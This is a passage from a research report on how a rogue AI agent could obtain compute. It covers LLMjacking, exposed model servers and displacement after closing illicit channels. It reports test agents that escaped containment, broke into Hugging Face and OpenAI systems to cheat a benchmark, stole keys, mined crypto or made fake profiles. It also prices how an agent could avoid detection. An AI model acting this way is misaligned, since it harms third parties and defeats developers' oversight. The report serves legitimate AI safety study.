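Prices are more informative than attempts. Cohen and Fogel traced part of the activity to a business that resells access to more than 30 AI providers at 40–60% below the official price. Their employer sells protection against this crime, but anyone could check the advertised discounts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a substantial market in unofficial access, with deceptive claims about which models the sellers provide. If some customers pay for a leading model and get a cheaper one, the real discount is smaller than advertised.

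Even so, resale turns stolen compute into money far more efficiently than mining does.

| Use of the stolen compute | Channel | Victim's cost for each $1 the thief gains | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining in the browser of a Windows PC (2018) | Device | $7–36 | Figures for one PC |
| Mining on hijacked cloud machines (2022) | Server | $53 | Sysdig's estimate |
| Mining on free cloud accounts (2022) | Account | Over $600 | Sysdig's estimate |
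| Mining on unpaid cloud accounts (2021) | Account | About $3.50 | The Parks prosecution |
| Reselling stolen access to AI services (2026) | Account | $1.70–2.50 | Advertised discounts |

Parks did much better than other miners partly because he could mine Ether, Ethereum's currency, which brought good returns when mined on GPUs. That option ended in September 2022, when Ethereum stopped using miners. The ratios may explain why Morin calls LLMjacking "the new cryptomining". But criminals haven't abandoned mining. In *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked*, Fadilpašić (July 2026) described intruders who took over the software that connects companies to paid AI models and used it to mine cryptocurrency.

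The resale market makes stolen compute more expensive for a rogue agent, because thieves can sell it to other customers. If thieves sold GPU time at the same discounts as AI access, an H100 would cost the agent $1.10–1.64 an hour instead of a few cents. An agent running a small model might pay about 30 cents an hour for the equivalent in hijacked gaming PCs, if each PC cost 10 cents an hour. Devices could then be cheaper than accounts, unlike in the theoretical example, which used invented prices, and hardening them would raise the agent's costs. An agent that could steal accounts itself wouldn't pay the market price, but it couldn't sell the accounts it used, which would be a loss if it were short of money.

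### Exposed model servers

Some owners accidentally leave AI servers open to the internet, so anyone can use them without a stolen password. The evidence usually comes from scans for Ollama, a popular program for running AI models on one's own hardware, which has no built-in password protection.

SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, found a total of 175,108 such machines over 293 days of scanning, but most were not available for long. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet every day for a year and found 152,137 addresses in total, but only about 13,000 on an average day. Over a quarter appeared on only one day, and the median was five days. These figures may count some machines more than once, because home connections often change address.

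Most of the exposed machines are also small. The model Xu and colleagues saw most often has 135 million parameters and would run on a phone. SentinelLABS found that models with 8–14 billion parameters were the most common size, on 26% of machines, and that about 5,000 capable machines were online 87% of the time. If each of these had a good gaming card, worth about a third of an H100, they would supply roughly 1,450 H100-equivalents at any moment, though many are probably weaker than that. This is just under a thousandth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. An agent with a small model could still run thousands of copies on them.

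Many of these machines may be home PCs. Among addresses whose names revealed the network type, Xu and colleagues attributed 57% to cloud and hosting companies and 22% to home and telecoms connections. SentinelLABS put the share on consumer and telecoms networks at 56% by one classification and 32% by another. So perhaps a fifth to a half of exposed AI machines belong to the device channel, and their owners have already installed everything an agent needs.

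Owners of exposed machines rarely update the software. For each of five known flaws, Xu and colleagues checked the addresses running a version older than the fix, and at most 2.9% had upgraded by the end of the study. The share of outdated versions fell for most of the flaws, but mainly because old machines disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. Waiting for owners to patch would accomplish little, but ten cloud and hosting providers accounted for 47% of all observations, and they could warn their customers or change the default settings. Securing nearly half of the exposed machines through ten companies is far easier than persuading more than 99% of device owners to act.

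Larger machines are exposed too. In November 2025 the security company Oligo counted more than 230,000 reachable servers running Ray, a program that coordinates work across a cluster, and reported that attackers were using some of them for mining. A Ray cluster may contain hundreds of GPUs or none, so total capacity can't be estimated from the count. But one badly secured GPU cluster could supply more compute than all the exposed home machines an agent could find.

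In October 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec described an AI agent that looks for exposed models to run on. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, explains that the criminals behind it sent its complete instructions to a decoy they mistook for a real AI server. They instructed the model to find new targets, steal passwords and data, and install mining software, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The instructions included about 74 software tools, some for controlling networks of hijacked machines.

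The decoy didn't run any of the tools, so the report is evidence of what the criminals intended, not of how many servers they captured. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests, most of which were scans of AI servers, attempts to use stolen keys and searches for exposed files (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense*). The agent was not rogue, since it was following its operators' instructions.

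Symantec's researchers thought the criminals used strangers' AI servers and stolen keys to avoid paying, to stay anonymous and to keep their own accounts from being banned. A rogue agent would have the same reasons. The criminals ran the model, the demanding part of the work, on machines already set up for it. A day later, the decoy received a second request with a script for installing mining software. The script seemed to target camera servers, small machines that were powerful enough for mining but not for running the agent.

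Other criminals have also chosen to use exposed AI servers. Zenity Labs' *Bring Your Own Agent* describes three operators who used its decoy AI servers to run hacking tools or a coding agent between March and May 2026. In June, Sysdig saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool. These are only a few cases, and decoy AI servers can't attract anyone who prefers to hijack household PCs.

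### How a rogue agent differs from a criminal

Criminals steal compute for profit and ignore machines that don't earn enough. Mining cryptocurrency on a home PC brings in a cent or so a day, and a thief can usually make more by renting out the PC's internet address. An agent that wants to keep running would value the same PC for its memory and graphics card. The lack of a large criminal trade in household compute is therefore weak evidence that an agent wouldn't want it. Evidence that criminals can break into devices applies more directly to an agent, because it would face the same security measures.

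An agent might also want compute on a larger scale. Most illicit mining operations stay small. Members of criminal forums studied by Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil considered fewer than 2,000 hijacked machines a good compromise between earnings and staying unnoticed, since mining pools ban accounts that look like botnets. An agent running its own model doesn't need a pool, so this limit wouldn't apply to it. But if it wanted thousands of GPUs, it would have to take far more than almost any known thief has taken. Parks, the best precedent for a theft that large, depended on two companies' willingness to wait for payment.

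The largest difference between a miner and an AI agent may be how much each loses by being discovered. A miner loses only the machine's future income, because the owner usually deletes the software and forgets about it. An owner who finds a copy of a missing AI model could set off a search for all the others, so an agent has more reason than a miner to prefer machines that nobody watches. Half the routers that Bijmans followed were clean again within 18 days, while 30% of infections lasted more than 50 days. If moving to a new machine costs an agent $20, as in the theoretical example, that adds only about 5 cents an hour to the price of a device used for 18 days, but $2 an hour to the price of a cloud account that lasts ten hours.

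## Incidents in which AI agents took resources without permission

AI agents have broken into companies' servers and used strangers' accounts without their developers intending it. In nearly all the cases reported by autumn 2026, the agents were running on hardware that a developer or tester had given them. Sourbut distinguishes four types of rogue activity. Two had occurred, breaking into systems and breaking out of containment, but there had been no full escape or infiltration. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what agents could reach, but not of where an agent would go if it had to find its own compute.

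### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI tried to keep the agents off the internet, and it switched off some safeguards to measure their full abilities. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

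Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study the risks of AI, also investigated the agents' behavior. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, draws on six days at OpenAI, more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers used AI agents to do most of the reading. These readers made mistakes, so the report's figures are approximate.

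OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity during an ExploitGym test. Staff on call let the test continue. |
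| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents have taken over an internal server. It closes the route they used and restarts the tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet. |
| 9 July | Agents take over a container that a customer is running at Modal, a cloud company. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 keys to Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset. |
| 11 July | Agents run their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. |
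| 13 July | Hugging Face locks the agents out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face. |

By the time OpenAI learned that its own agents were probably responsible, 12 days had passed since they reached the internet and nine since they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face had locked them out a week before OpenAI found out. OpenAI had also missed a chance in June, when staff traced the unusual activity to an ExploitGym test and decided that they didn't need to stop it.

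### What the agents were after

The agents were trying to pass the test. The 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved in OpenAI's evaluations, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among these 198. Many agents concluded that their task was impossible and looked for a way to cheat. They thought Hugging Face might hold information about the scoring.

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing several motives for each. Ninety-seven wanted the scoring program or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 66 wanted infrastructure or login details that the agents could share. Compute was not among the seven motives listed. These agents had little need to gather it, since they ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, but an agent that gathers shared infrastructure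 because it might help with a test could plausibly gather compute for the same reason.

The agents also did not act as though they wanted to keep running. Each had a limited compute budget, and some recruited agents that had little left to volunteer for experiments that would probably end the volunteers' runs. Another agent told one volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath", and the volunteer decided to go ahead.

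Early on 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time, probably because some outside process ended their runs, and the attack soon died down. By then the agents had administrator-level access to another company's machines, but no one has reported that they had a copy of a model running there. Neither OpenAI nor Wijk and colleagues report that any weights left OpenAI.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were each instructed to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. This conflicts with the view of a security expert quoted in Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, who says the system did exactly what people told it to do. The expert also blames careless engineers and warns against confusing capability with intent.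 Carelessness may explain how the agents got onto the internet.

OpenAI found that its agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but an escaped copy might run without them, so tests without them may be closer to a rogue agent's conditions.

### Other companies' servers

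The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the machines that process datasets people upload. Less than 13 hours after taking control of the first one, they had administrator-level access to several of the company's clusters. They used this access mainly to look for information, and downloaded four private collections of code.

It is unclear how much compute the agents could have taken. OpenAI doesn't report whether any of the 41 workers had a GPU, and machines that process datasets often don't need one. The internal model is about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the workers may not have been able to run it. But the agents could also list what one cluster contained and start programs on others, so an agent that needed GPUs could have looked for them there.

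The customer had left the container at Modal, a walled-off environment for running software, open to anyone. The agents used it for about four days because it let them run scripts and connect to other websites more freely than their own environments did. Like the cameras in Guan and colleagues' test of a worm, it was a place to attack from and not an important source of processing power. Modal said its own platform was unaffected.

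Hugging Face's administrators and Modal's customer could have kept the agents off these machines, but no household could have. The liability Buterin proposes would have applied to both the administrators and the customer if the agents had then caused a catastrophe.

The incident also provides rare data on how long agents can keep such machines. Hugging Face locked the agents out about two days after they first ran commands on its servers, far sooner than the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion. If each move costs an agent $20, as in the theoretical example, moving every two days adds about 42 cents an hour to the price of a server. A single careful agent might last longer, because hundreds of agents are easy to notice and Wijk and colleagues found that these agents rarely reasoned about hiding from people.

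Other developers' agents have broken into servers too. According to the security company Sophos, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents in which Claude had compromised a real organisation's production systems, the earliest in April 2026. Simonnet, in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, counts four organisations that have reported such cases, including Meta, which heard about its own from a testing partner. In two of the cases the testers had left internet access on, so the agents didn't need to escape the test environment before breaking into servers.

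### Exposed keys and false identities

OpenAI's agents mostly used account keys that other people had exposed online. Besides the 14 Hugging Face keys, they found one for an account at a company that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and stored files there for four days. Hardening devices would have protected these accounts only if thieves had taken the keys from a hijacked device, which OpenAI does not report.

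The accounts supplied storage and data more than compute. The clearest exception was in May, when agents in an unrelated research run used an exposed key to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's app-hosting service, though such a program needs very little processing power.

In July, agents took potentially far more valuable keys from Hugging Face's own systems, including login details for its cloud environments and dozens of keys to other companies' services. Some cloud keys can be used to start new machines, but OpenAI describes agents using the stolen ones only to find and copy data.

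Agents had less success opening new accounts. On 10 July some tried to register with Hugging Face, but OpenAI told the investigators that it had not seen any succeed. Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots because they connected from an OpenAI server.

Household devices came closest to playing a part in the case of one agent whose connections Hugging Face kept blocking. The agent apparently planned to try internet addresses that might look residential, though Wijk and colleagues are unsure of that part of its reasoning. If that reading is right, the agent had a use for a home internet address but not for a home computer's processor.

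Agents have invented identities in other tests. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. Fortune reports that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles and attacked service providers. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* also reports attempts to trick people into putting malware into an open-source project. Neither outlet reports that a fake profile got an agent any compute, and a profile that fools a programmer might not satisfy a cloud company that requires a valid bank card.

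### Machines where the agents already worked

OpenAI's agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own systems. On 19 July some gained control of a cluster in its cloud environment, started programs there, and read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets. Early the next day, responders shut down six sets of programs that agents had started and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. The agents used a facility from inside without authorisation, but OpenAI does not report that they ran extra copies of a model.

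ROME, an AI agent, took GPU time to mine cryptocurrency while an Alibaba-affiliated laboratory was training it. Meyer writes in *When AI Goes Rogue* that nobody had told ROME to mine and that the engineers first suspected a human intruder. ROME did not use the GPUs to run more copies of itself. Mining could pay for rented compute, but it earns so little per GPU-hour that an agent trying to keep itself running would do far better to use the GPUs directly.

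METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents plausibly had both the ability and a reason to start a small "rogue deployment", in which some of them run without any human knowing or agreeing. They could not hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

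Wiblin (2026) says in *Landmark new METR report* that a tester working inside Anthropic found room for roughly one copy of an existing frontier model. For a model with 10 trillion parameters, that would take about 160 H100s. Wiblin says agents have a motive to seek extra compute because it helps them finish tasks, which developers train them to do by almost any means while limiting their compute.

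The July incident fits METR's conclusion fairly well. Agents operated on the internet for 12 days before OpenAI understood what they had done, but staff worked it out within about a day of starting to investigate the alert of 19 July. METR's conclusion is about what agents could do, not what they had done. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. But as of June, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside an artificial scenario.

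### Paying for compute

Cases of agents renting compute without permission are hard to find. The anonymous *Rogue AI Agent Tracker* lists an agent that set up more Amazon cloud servers than it needed to scan a network. This is weak evidence, and the agent was probably overspending on its operator's task rather than renting machines to run itself.

One reason may be that agents rarely have their own money. In a test that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.7 had $5,000 and four days of internet access to make as much money as possible, and it made nothing in any of four runs. Still, $5,000 would rent an A100 for about five months, enough to keep a small agent running while it looked for income, but it would rent 160 H100s for only 11 hours.

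None of these incidents involved an agent buying chips or hijacking household devices to run on, but the agents generally had hardware already.

### When agents lost a resource

Wiblin also describes a small case of substitution. Claude Opus 4.6 was told to solve a problem using GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but the account for it had no credit left. The agent searched online for a free AI model and used that instead, so it didn't need to hijack anything. However, it was looking for another model's answers rather than a place to run itself.

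OpenAI closed the internet route its agents had been using on 5 and 6 July and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents were online by another route. When Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July, some of the remaining agents waited for access to return, while others attacked OpenAI's internal server again and gained administrator access to it.

These episodes support the objection's premise that an agent blocked from one route will look for another. But OpenAI could also stop the agents themselves, because they had never left its hardware. It began shutting down the tests on 19 July and stopped all use of the internal model on 25 July.

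## Natural experiments: what offenders and buyers did when one channel closed

The objection to hardening devices is strongest if a rogue agent would replace nearly all the compute it lost. In natural experiments, a law, a raid or a business decision closes one route to something people want, and researchers can see what they do next. Sellers of cyberattacks recovered within weeks of police raids, and Chinese companies that could no longer buy the best American AI chips rented many of them abroad, but car thieves replaced only part of what they lost.

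### Hijackers and car thieves

Far fewer people hijacked planes after American airports installed metal detectors in 1973. To find out what terrorists did instead, Enders and Sandler studied quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. They modelled how different types of attack rise and fall together, and tested whether the counts changed after each new policy. After the detectors arrived, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations rose.

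It is hard to say how much of the loss terrorists made up, because an assassination doesn't replace a hijacking in the way that a rented GPU replaces a hijacked one. Counting incidents therefore can't show whether the groups achieved as much as before. The study also had no comparison group without detectors. Public Safety Canada summarises a review that found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures and described displacement after metal detectors as only a possibility.

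The evidence on cars is better. From 1998, the European Union required every new car to have an immobiliser, an electronic device that prevents the engine from starting without the right key. *The Engine Immobilizer* (Van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) compares thefts in the Netherlands between 1995 and 2008 across car models and years of manufacture. It estimates that immobilisers halved the risk of theft on average, even after counting the extra thefts of cars without one. Because the EU rule determined which cars had the device, the result doesn't simply reflect careful owners buying more protection. But we can't tell from data on car thefts whether some thieves took up burglary instead.

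Russell Webster describes British Home Office research that compared countries where car immobilisers became standard at different speeds. Immobilisers had little effect at first because thieves switched to older cars, but theft fell sharply once most cars had them.

Securing a majority is much easier than securing the 99.5% of devices required in the theoretical example. The threshold was probably lower for cars partly because a thief has to find and steal them one at a time, while an agent can try millions of devices automatically, and partly because the unprotected cars were old and worth less. Older PCs might also be worth less to an agent, since the graphics cards it would want are mostly in newer machines. If manufacturers made new PCs harder to hijack, they might protect much of the useful compute long before most households replaced their old ones.

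Immobilisers are therefore good evidence that hardening by manufacturers can make one kind of target scarce. They are weaker evidence that hardening would deny an agent compute, because an agent that can't hijack a PC may be able to rent a GPU, whereas someone who wanted to steal a car could only turn to other cars.

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which makes a particular crime harder or riskier to commit, for example with locks or cameras. The evaluations included 574 checks for side effects. Crime seemed to have moved elsewhere in 26% of the checks, and in 27% it also fell where the measures weren't in place. In the 13 studies with enough data to compare amounts, less crime moved on average than the measures prevented.

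According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, the 26% is the share of results that two reviewers judged "consistent with" displacement, not the share of crime that moved, and it should be treated only as a general guide. Evaluators also tend to look for displacement to places and crimes they have already thought of. The review is still a good reason to doubt that offenders always replace what they lose, but an agent can try targets in another country within a minute, unlike most burglars.

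### Browser mining after Coinhive

The company Coinhive gave website owners code for mining Monero on their visitors' PCs and kept 30% of the coins. Criminals soon began adding the code to other people's websites. Coinhive closed in March 2019, which suddenly removed the most popular tool for this kind of cryptojacking.

About eight months after Coinhive closed, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues (2020), in *Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, rechecked 2,770 websites that other researchers had found mining before the closure. Only 24 of them, less than 1%, were still mining. In a manual check of 500 of the sites, 344 had no mining code left, 92 were offline, 58 still had code that called Coinhive's defunct servers, and six had a working replacement.

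Those 24 sites used eight different mining scripts, and Varlioglu and colleagues found 632 sites across the web when they searched for the same scripts. More than 30,000 sites had contained Coinhive's code in November 2017, so the replacements they found amounted to about 2% of that number. Other sites may have used scripts that they didn't search for.

Few website owners seem to have switched to a substitute, but many would probably have stopped mining anyway, because Monero had lost as much as 85% of its value in the year before the closure. Coinhive said that the business was no longer economically viable, and *SoK* (2021) gives the same reason. Earlier, when mining still paid well and companies started blocking Coinhive, its users seem to have moved to less well-known services, according to *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018). The study of the closure also covered only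 websites, so it would have missed any criminals who had started mining on hijacked servers.

The Coinhive case is therefore weak evidence about how a rogue agent would behave. Website owners give up mining when the coins lose their value, but an agent wants the computation itself and would not have that reason to stop.

### Police raids on DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or an internet connection with traffic until it stops working. DDoS-for-hire services, known as booters, sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month. Police have raided booters several times but left some open, so researchers have been able to watch the market recover.

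In December 2018 police seized the web addresses of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that many other booters remained, and that one of the 15 was back among the million most popular websites three days later. It was using an address that someone had registered in June and left unused until the seizure.

The most detailed evidence comes from a larger campaign four years later. On 14 December 2022 police seized the addresses of 48 booters, about half of those in operation. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) compared weekly attack counts in four datasets with what earlier trends and the time of year would predict. They found that attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% and recovered within about six weeks. Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, half of those within 19 hours, but their new sites got 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones.

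If attacks were 20–40% lower for the whole six weeks, the raid prevented about 2–5% of a year's attacks. This may be an overestimate, because attacks often fall around Christmas. In May 2023 police seized the web addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had already raided in December. All 11 came back, about half within 42 hours, and attacks did not clearly fall.

The same researchers say in Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* that the recovery came from a scattering of smaller services, so it didn't depend on the raided booters winning back their customers. Police had also missed the two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters claimed to have carried out. Closing half of the services therefore removed much less than half of the market's capacity. Hardening could fail in the same way if owners secured most devices but not the ones with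 the best graphics cards.

Booter operators also seemed to learn from being raided. They took a median of eight hours to get a site running at a newly registered address after the first raid, and two hours after the second. The share of seized addresses registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%. There were too few booters for a statistical test, but both changes are what one would expect if operators were preparing for the next raid.

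In April 2026, 21 countries took down another 53 addresses, arrested four people and sent warnings to more than 75,000 customers, according to Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF* (2026). Cloudflare (2026), a company that protects websites from these attacks, saw the volume of attack traffic fall after April and named the raid as a possible reason. But it also blocked 805 attacks of more than a terabit per second between April and June, up from 130 in the previous three months. Attacks using one method of bouncing traffic off companies' exposed servers grew almost sevenfold. Some attackers may have switched from hijacked devices to exposed servers, but Cloudflare had no comparison group and didn't say the raid caused the change.

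### The banks behind spam

Closing a channel can do more damage if few organisations control it. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko and colleagues (2011) looked for such a bottleneck in the spam trade, from the email to the delivery of the goods. They collected three months of spam, traced the web addresses and servers that it led to, and made more than 100 purchases to see which banks took the payments. A handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the medicines, fake luxury goods and software that spammers advertised.

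Spammers sent much of their email from hijacked PCs and could replace any they lost. Replacing a bank was slower and more expensive, because few banks would accept spammers as customers. This suggests that pressuring a few banks would have hurt spammers more than cleaning up millions of PCs. The study did not test this prediction, since it mapped the trade without closing any part of it.

In 2017 PayPal shut down accounts that belonged to booters, and Vu and colleagues report that the booters' revenue fell significantly. The booters then switched to cryptocurrency, so losing PayPal hurt them only until they found another way to get paid. Spammers might have found the same switch harder, because someone buying medicine by credit card may be less willing to use cryptocurrency than a teenager buying an attack.

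A rogue agent's situation differs again, because it would be paying for compute instead of collecting money from customers. Cutting off its payments could stop it from renting compute but wouldn't affect servers it had hijacked. The agent could also pay in cryptocurrency from the start, if it found a GPU seller willing to accept that.

### AI chips that Chinese companies could not buy

US export controls on AI chips are the closest parallel to closing a compute channel, because the buyers wanted compute itself. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in October 2023. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules. Chinese companies could still make chips in China, buy smuggled ones, or rent them in other countries.

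ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how much compute Chinese companies had obtained from each source by about the end of 2025, for a total of roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A separate estimate for ChinaTalk, based on what Chinese AI companies would need to train and run their models, was almost the same, though its author says both could be wrong.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents (median estimate) | 90% range | Share of total |
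|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chips made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

#### Smuggling

Estimates of how many AI chips are smuggled into China depend heavily on assumptions about how much smuggling goes undetected. CNAS (2025), a think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a possible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On its median estimate, smuggled chips made up 10% of the AI training compute China acquired that year.

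Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) averaged the results of two methods to get its higher median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. The first method started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists had reported missing, then scaled that number up to account for undetected cases. The result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10% and 80%. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each seemed to sell.

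Two alleged cases account for most of the 300,000. The larger one involves servers made by the American company Supermicro. According to Fortune (2026), prosecutors accuse its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw of a $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty.

Trade records also suggest large-scale smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers can evidently move far more chips than investigators can trace individually. When the research group C4ADS (2026) looked for individual shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, it identified only 50, worth about $13.4 million.

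Epoch AI cites a Financial Times report that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips between April and July 2025, while the H20 restriction was in force. After the United States lifted it in July, demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. Buyers apparently preferred the legal chip and turned to smugglers when they couldn't get it.

#### Renting abroad

Chinese companies also responded to the H20 restriction by training more of their models in other countries. Techzine reports that this increased steadily from April 2025, especially in Southeast Asia. Renting chips abroad in this way was legal under US law as of May 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), which gives the example of Tencent agreeing to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips. W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026)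 reports that ByteDance planned to use another 36,000 there. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, ByteDance's deal alone would supply about 90,000 H100-equivalents.

The total is the least certain number in ChinaTalk's estimate, because cloud companies don't publish how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents and thought the low end more likely. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reported that a US agency was still trying to map these rentals in August 2026.

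#### How much of the lost supply they replaced

The share of lost chips that Chinese companies replaced depends on how many they would have had without the restrictions, which nobody knows. If we assume they would have had a certain share of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025, their loss is that number minus the 1.36 million they bought legally or made themselves. Smuggling and foreign rentals together supplied 1.48 million, and dividing this by the loss gives the share they replaced.

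| Assumed share of the world total without restrictions | H100-equivalents lost | Share replaced by smuggling and renting |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 1.64 million | 90% |
| 20% | 2.64 million | 56% |
| 30% | 4.64 million | 32% |

These results are very rough. With an assumed share of 20%, the low ends of ChinaTalk's ranges for smuggling and rental give 30%, and the high ends give more than 100%. Chinese companies would have rented some chips abroad even without the restrictions, so the table probably overstates how much they replaced. But it also leaves out any increase in Chinese chipmaking that the restrictions caused.

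Renting probably mattered more than smuggling. Rentals supplied 69% of the replacement compute on ChinaTalk's medians, and 61% with Epoch AI's higher figure for smuggling. If rentals had been impossible and smuggling had stayed the same, Chinese companies would have replaced only 17% of the loss in the middle row. In practice, they would have tried to smuggle more.

If the objection is right, hardening devices would have a similar result, because closing one channel accomplishes much less if buyers can rent the same thing. The Chinese companies replaced a closed channel with rental on an enormous scale, but they were large, legal businesses that could sign contracts for five to seven years, so their case doesn't show that a rogue agent could rent.

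#### When rentals became harder too

By November 2026 the rental channel was also narrowing. Downing's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers and that the black-market price of a rack of B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) describes a US rule aimed at the same rentals.

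Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's AI GPUs are cheaper to rent in China* reports that small Chinese companies once charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, around 40% less than American companies. That price isn't directly comparable with the later one, because the A100 is a much older chip and China had bought nearly 200,000 of them before the ban. But a jump in the black-market price when rentals become scarce fits the theory that closing a second channel makes closing the first more effective. It is too early to know how much compute Chinese companies will lose.

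Chinese AI companies also reacted before all the new limits took effect. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026) reports that they were trying to rent more capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would tighten the rules. A rogue agent that expected a soft pause could likewise gather compute in advance by hijacking household PCs that the pause would leave running.

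### When people found it hard to switch

| Case | Direct effect | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Metal detectors, 1973 | Far fewer hijackings | More kidnappings, sieges and assassinations; share of the loss replaced unknown |
| Car immobilisers, from 1998 | Risk of theft halved, after allowing for displacement | Older cars at first |
| Coinhive's closure, 2019 | 99% of known mining sites stopped | 632 sites with other scripts, about 2% of Coinhive's earlier number |
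| Raid on 48 booters, 2022 | 20–40% fewer attacks | Full recovery in about six weeks |
| Raid on 11 booters, 2023 | No clear effect | All 11 came back |
| Chip export controls, 2022–25 | Loss of perhaps 1.6–4.6 million H100-equivalents | Perhaps 32–90% replaced by smuggling and renting |

Displacement was generally larger where the alternative was cheap, familiar and safe. A booter operator needed only a new web address, which took a few hours to set up. Chinese companies that rented chips abroad were doing something legal that they already knew how to do. Smuggling chips was harder because buyers might pay 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, the people who arranged it risked prison, and Nvidia wouldn't repair the chips. Smuggling supplied less compute than renting, although the estimates' ranges overlap. Car thieves had to learn to defeat an immobiliser or settle for an older car, and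 many did neither.

Coinhive is an exception to this pattern. Other mining scripts were easy to find and no riskier to use, but hardly anyone switched to them, because mining was no longer profitable. People replace a lost channel only if they still want what it provided. Terrorists don't fit the pattern neatly either, because kidnapping is hardly safer for them than hijacking.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, especially when they differ in so many ways. None of the studies looked at a case where one alternative became more expensive while its risk and difficulty stayed the same. The pattern is plausible mainly because it agrees with the theory of substitution.

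### Which obstacles would remain for an AI agent

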